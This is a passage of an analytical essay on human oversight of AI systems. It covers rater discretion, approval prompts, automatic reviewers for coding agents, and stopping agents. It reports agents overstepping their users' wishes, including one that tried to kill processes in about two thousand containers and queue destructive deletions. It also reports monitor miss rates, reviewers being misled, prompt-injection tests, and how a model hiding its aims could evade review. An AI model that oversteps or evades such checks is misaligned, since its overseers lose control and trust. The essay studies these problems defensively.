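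To measure this, Buyl and colleagues took two public collections of human choices between pairs of answers and asked GPT-4o which answer each of 21 principles favoured. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, raters still chose the other answer in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's collection. In a collection from Peking University, they did so in 14–20% of cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality.

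The raters had not been working from the 21 principles, so they broke no rule they had been given, and Buyl and colleagues go too far in calling these choices arbitrary. GPT-4o may also have misread some answers. It went against the agreed principles less than 1% of the time when Buyl and colleagues tested it as a rater, but GPT-4o had also determined what the principles favoured.

These raters seem to have had plenty of discretion. Anthropic said that when collecting its data, it largely let them use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI was more selective in an earlier project, where one of its four criteria for choosing raters was how often they agreed with its researchers. This resembles a content moderator's accuracy score, except that it was used to decide who got the work. A rater who disagreed for good reasons would have been less likely to be hired.

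The imbalance could grow as developers ask models to use more judgement. The January 2026 constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude mostly explains why the model should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Suppose a company wanted that kind of judgement but held its raters to a detailed checklist and a two-minute timer. A rater might think that the tired person needed a direct answer, yet have to mark it down because the checklist favoured the referral. The raters would then have less discretion than the model they were helping to train, and the reward model would learn to apply the checklist instead of the judgement the company had wanted to teach.

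Giving raters more freedom wouldn't guarantee that the model would use discretion as they did. Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed in a conflict. On Anthropic's data, two reward models ordered about 14% and 20% of the pairs of principles differently from the human raters. The two language models trained with them differed on 71% and 44%. Before that training, they differed on 69% and 39%, so the training brought neither model closer to the raters. Both language models were small by current standards, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

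Some developers have an AI model make the comparisons instead. In an earlier version of Anthropic's method, the model drew one principle from a written list each time it compared two answers. When principles conflicted, the draw could determine which one applied. This arrangement left raters no discretion and gave a great deal to the people who wrote the list and chose how to use it.

### Asking only about actions that matter

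The most direct remedy for too many approval prompts is to send people fewer of them. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 actions, which needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, but a second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

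At ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take two hours. Three questions at 15 minutes each would take 45 minutes, so the user could examine each one properly and still save time. But the user never sees the 713 approved actions, and the illustration doesn't show how many were mistakes. To find out, a company could check a random sample of them.

Somebody also has to decide which actions matter. Ghanem suggests five criteria: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can check it, and whether an attacker could be influencing it. Correcting a spelling mistake in a private file is low-risk on all five, while paying a new supplier based on an emailed invoice is risky on most of them. A person should probably approve that payment even if the agent has made a thousand others without trouble.

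These criteria would also support asking people about plans more often than about steps. In the branches example, a plan that named the shared server would have let the user object before the agent wrote any command. An agent may still depart from an approved plan when a step fails, as happened when the internal upload failed. A tool could ask the user again before the agent departs from the plan, but something would have to detect that it was about to.

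Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports it. Such a rule would produce thousands of approvals and little review. Anthropic proposes asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. This is a better test, but it is harder to enforce because regulators can count approvals more easily than they can judge whether someone could intervene.

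The agent can also decide when to ask for clarification. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. Questions are more likely to be useful on complex tasks, but they can't be the only safeguard, because an agent that has confidently misunderstood an instruction has no reason to ask about it.

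### How good are automatic reviewers?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. How well it works depends heavily on the kind of danger. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes cases that nobody noticed.

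In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People answering permission prompts make the same mistake of interpretation, and Anthropic had not found a fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It concluded that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off their prompts, but arguably worse for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

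Later tests were more favourable. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented dangerous actions. Auto mode missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people chose their own settings, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

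Another result is due more to the agents than to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read (prompt injection). None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no reviewer and no prompts, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent.

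Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of dangerous commands still got through in Anthropic's main experiment. OpenAI's reviewer caught about 90% of invented cases in which an agent overreached, but testers found ways to mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

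A reviewer built from the same kind of model as the agent may share its blind spots. Ghanem cites research that found models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. He suggests using different kinds of checker, including ordinary programs that apply fixed rules. A rule that blocks every upload to an unknown address is crude, but it applies regardless of the agent's reason for the upload.

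### Who decides what the reviewer allows?

An automatic reviewer saves users time, but whether it gives them back discretion depends on who configures it. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, Codex keeps the same sandbox and approval policy when the feature is on, and the only change is who reviews the requests. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, that reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. The reviewer now decides what counts as clear enough, which the user used to decide at each prompt.

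Anthropic divides the decisions more explicitly. It writes the fixed part of the reviewer's instructions, which covers how to work out what a command does and whether the user authorised it. One rule is that "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction to go ahead. Some users will have meant it as an instruction, but Anthropic applies the same rule to everyone. Customers can specify which servers and services to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow.

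This gives a developer working alone discretion over rules rather than individual cases. They no longer approve each upload, but they can decide which destinations are safe, and can think about it when no agent is waiting. That may be a better use of their judgement. The default settings still matter a lot because many people will never change them.

An employee has less control because a company's administrators can choose the default for everyone, turn auto mode off, or add actions that the reviewer must never approve, even when an employee asks for them. This moves discretion to the administrators and Anthropic, the same kind of shift that Bovens and Zouridis described. An employee who knows that a blocked upload is harmless may have to leave auto mode or run the command by hand, which makes disagreeing with the reviewer harder again.

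Administrators have good reason to set some of these limits. A hurried employee shouldn't be able to send customer records to a public website, and colleagues have an interest in preventing that too. But somebody should review the rules as well as the actions. A company could record which blocks employees try to get around and which approved actions they later regret, then give the people who see these problems a way to change the settings. Otherwise, they will be like the Facebook reviewers who could restore one copy of a cartoon but couldn't remove it from the bank.

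### Undoing actions and stopping agents

Making an action reversible gives the overseer more time. If an agent moves files to a holding folder for a week instead of deleting them, the user has a week to notice a mistake, whereas they might spend ten seconds on an approval prompt. Claude Code already lets the agent edit files inside the project without review, because programmers keep earlier versions and can compare them.

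Somebody still has to notice the mistake before the week is over. Careful approval is most worthwhile for actions that can't be undone at all, such as sending an email or revealing a password. Such actions may be rare. If 0.8% of the developer's 200 prompts concerned irreversible actions, there would be one or two a day, and the developer would have time to spend 15 minutes on each. That share comes from a different group of agents, though, and prompts probably concern riskier actions than average.

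Stopping an agent is a different power from refusing a single step, and it depends more on speed. If an agent acts every five seconds and its overseer takes two minutes to realise that something is wrong, the agent will have taken 24 actions by then. Fifty copies with the same fault will have taken 1,200. If the overseer can stop only one session, the other 49 will continue to take a combined 588 actions a minute.

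At Anthropic, an agent once tried to shut down processes across about two thousand containers (isolated units, each running a program) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching the session would have had to understand the commands within seconds. To stop a fault that affected many sessions, that person would also have needed authority over all of them.

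Ghanem would have people keep this last-resort power, along with responsibility for the outcome and for deciding what the system should do. This works only if the agent can't reach the stop control or the logs and alerts that would lead someone to use it. A company could also stop every copy automatically if an agent interferes with its monitoring, and let a person decide when to restart. The company would then bear the consequences of delay while somebody investigates, and the investigator would need enough time and independence to refuse a restart.
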